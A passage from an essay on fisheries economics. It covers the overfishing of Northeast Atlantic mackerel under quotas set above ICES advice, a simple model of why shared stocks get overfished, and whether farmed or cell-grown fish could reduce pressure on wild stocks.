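| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | about 755,000 (forecast) |
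| 2026 | 174,357 | about 390,000 | about 400,000 (forecast) |

By 2025 the breeding stock had fallen to 2.74 million tonnes, below the 3.07 million at which it may no longer produce enough young. ICES therefore cut its advised catch for 2026 by 70%. That December, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes agreed on a total catch limit of 299,010 tonnes, 71% more than ICES advised. In the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four noted "with regret" that all six coastal parties had still not agreed on shares. They gave themselves 79.45% of the total, or about 237,600 tonnes, which was more than the entire catch ICES had advised.

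The EU fishing industry complained that the deal rewarded overfishing while the EU followed the advice, according to Fish Focus' *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU*. The European Commission (2026) calculated that the coastal parties' quotas came to about 108% of the 299,010 tonnes, before counting Russia. The Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026) reported that further talks in March made no progress. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which added another 22.5% of that tonnage.

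Each government's choice makes sense for its own country. Suppose that catching an extra tonne today is worth 1 to the country that takes it but reduces the value of future catches by 3, shared equally among six countries. The country gains 1 and loses 0.5, so it takes the tonne, and the six together lose 2. If only two countries shared the stock, the country taking the tonne would gain 1 but lose 1.5, so it would leave the fish in the sea.

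This may help explain why Norway and Russia do better with Barents Sea cod. They have shared that stock for decades, largely between themselves, and they agreed on quotas for 2027 despite continuing conflicts over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen (2026), *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). Far more countries claim a share of tuna. In November 2026 the countries that manage Atlantic tuna again failed to divide the yellowfin catch, even though fleets had exceeded the agreed total limit for 12 years (Bylett (2026), *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*). Because no country had its own share, none had to stop fishing when the fleets reached that limit.

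ICES advised a maximum mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, twice its advice for 2026, because the breeding stock had recovered to about 3.2 million tonnes. Are Salthaug, a Norwegian marine scientist, credits both the large cut in catches and a fair number of young fish joining the stock, according to Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026). He still sees a 33% risk that the stock will be below the critical level in 2028, even if everyone follows the advice. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reports that the new maximum is 11% less than boats were expected to catch in 2026.

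Ian Gatt, who represents Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, said the improvement "vindicates" the governments' decision on the 2026 limit (Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*), but a good result doesn't show that a risky decision was sensible. ICES had estimated a 57% chance that the stock would be below the critical level in 2027 with a catch of 299,010 tonnes, compared with 50% if governments followed its advice and 39% with no fishing. The actual catch was heading for 400,000 tonnes. The differences between those percentages are small enough that one more year of overfishing never seems to matter much, which helps explain why governments keep taking the risk.

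Some people in the industry doubt that there was serious overfishing. ICES revised its estimates of past stocks sharply upwards in 2025 (Quentin 2026), but it also raised its estimate of the critical level, and the stock was still below that level. Norwegian scientists quoted by FiskerForum add that the revision hardly affects the advised catch, because a larger estimated stock comes with a lower recommended rate of fishing.

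Governments can put some pressure on countries that stay outside a deal. Since 28 August 2026, the members of the region's fisheries commission have capped Russian mackerel catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. Members may not refuel boats that carry more than this or take fish from them at sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Solar-powered robot boats wouldn't need the fuel, but their owners would still need buyers for the fish. Britain will require cameras and sensors on mackerel boats in its waters from 2027. Machines can make it much harder to cheat on a quota, but the mackerel countries mostly exceed the advised catch openly, through quotas they publish themselves.

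### Would farmed fish end the problem?

Farms produced 103 million tonnes of aquatic animals in 2024, or 53% of the total, while the wild catch was 92 million tonnes and has stopped growing, according to Farming News. Robots could presumably build and run many more farms.

Farmed fish protect wild ones only by making them less profitable to catch. An open-access stock depends on the cost of fishing divided by the price of fish, and automation would reduce both. In the bay, with a boat that costs 1, the stock is 100 tonnes when fish sell for 1. If farmed fish halve the price, the stock recovers to 200. To bring it back to 500, the price would have to fall to 0.2, in proportion to the fall in the cost of a boat. If boats keep getting cheaper faster than farmed fish do, the wild stock will shrink even if farmed fish are plentiful.

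Some farms also need wild fish, because salmon and prawns eat feed that contains fishmeal and fish oil. Roughly a fifth of the world's wild catch goes to uses other than human food, mostly to make these two ingredients. Carp and mussels need little or none of them, and farmers can replace much of what other species need with soya, algae or insects. Cheap energy and labour would make this easier. Replacing the two ingredients completely would remove one of the main reasons to catch small fish such as anchovies.

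Fish grown from cells would need no wild catch for food. The American company Wildtype began selling cell-grown salmon in 2025, after the US food regulator raised no objections to its safety. Restaurants have served only tiny amounts so far, and it is too early to tell whether such fish can become cheap. If they do, and most people like them as much as cod, wild cod may not be worth catching even with a very cheap boat.

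Some people would probably still prefer wild fish, though. If rich diners paid 10 a tonne for the bay's fish and a boat still cost 1, open access would leave 10 tonnes in the water. A market too small for most people to notice could deplete the bay, so the bay would need a catch limit even if nobody depended on it for food.
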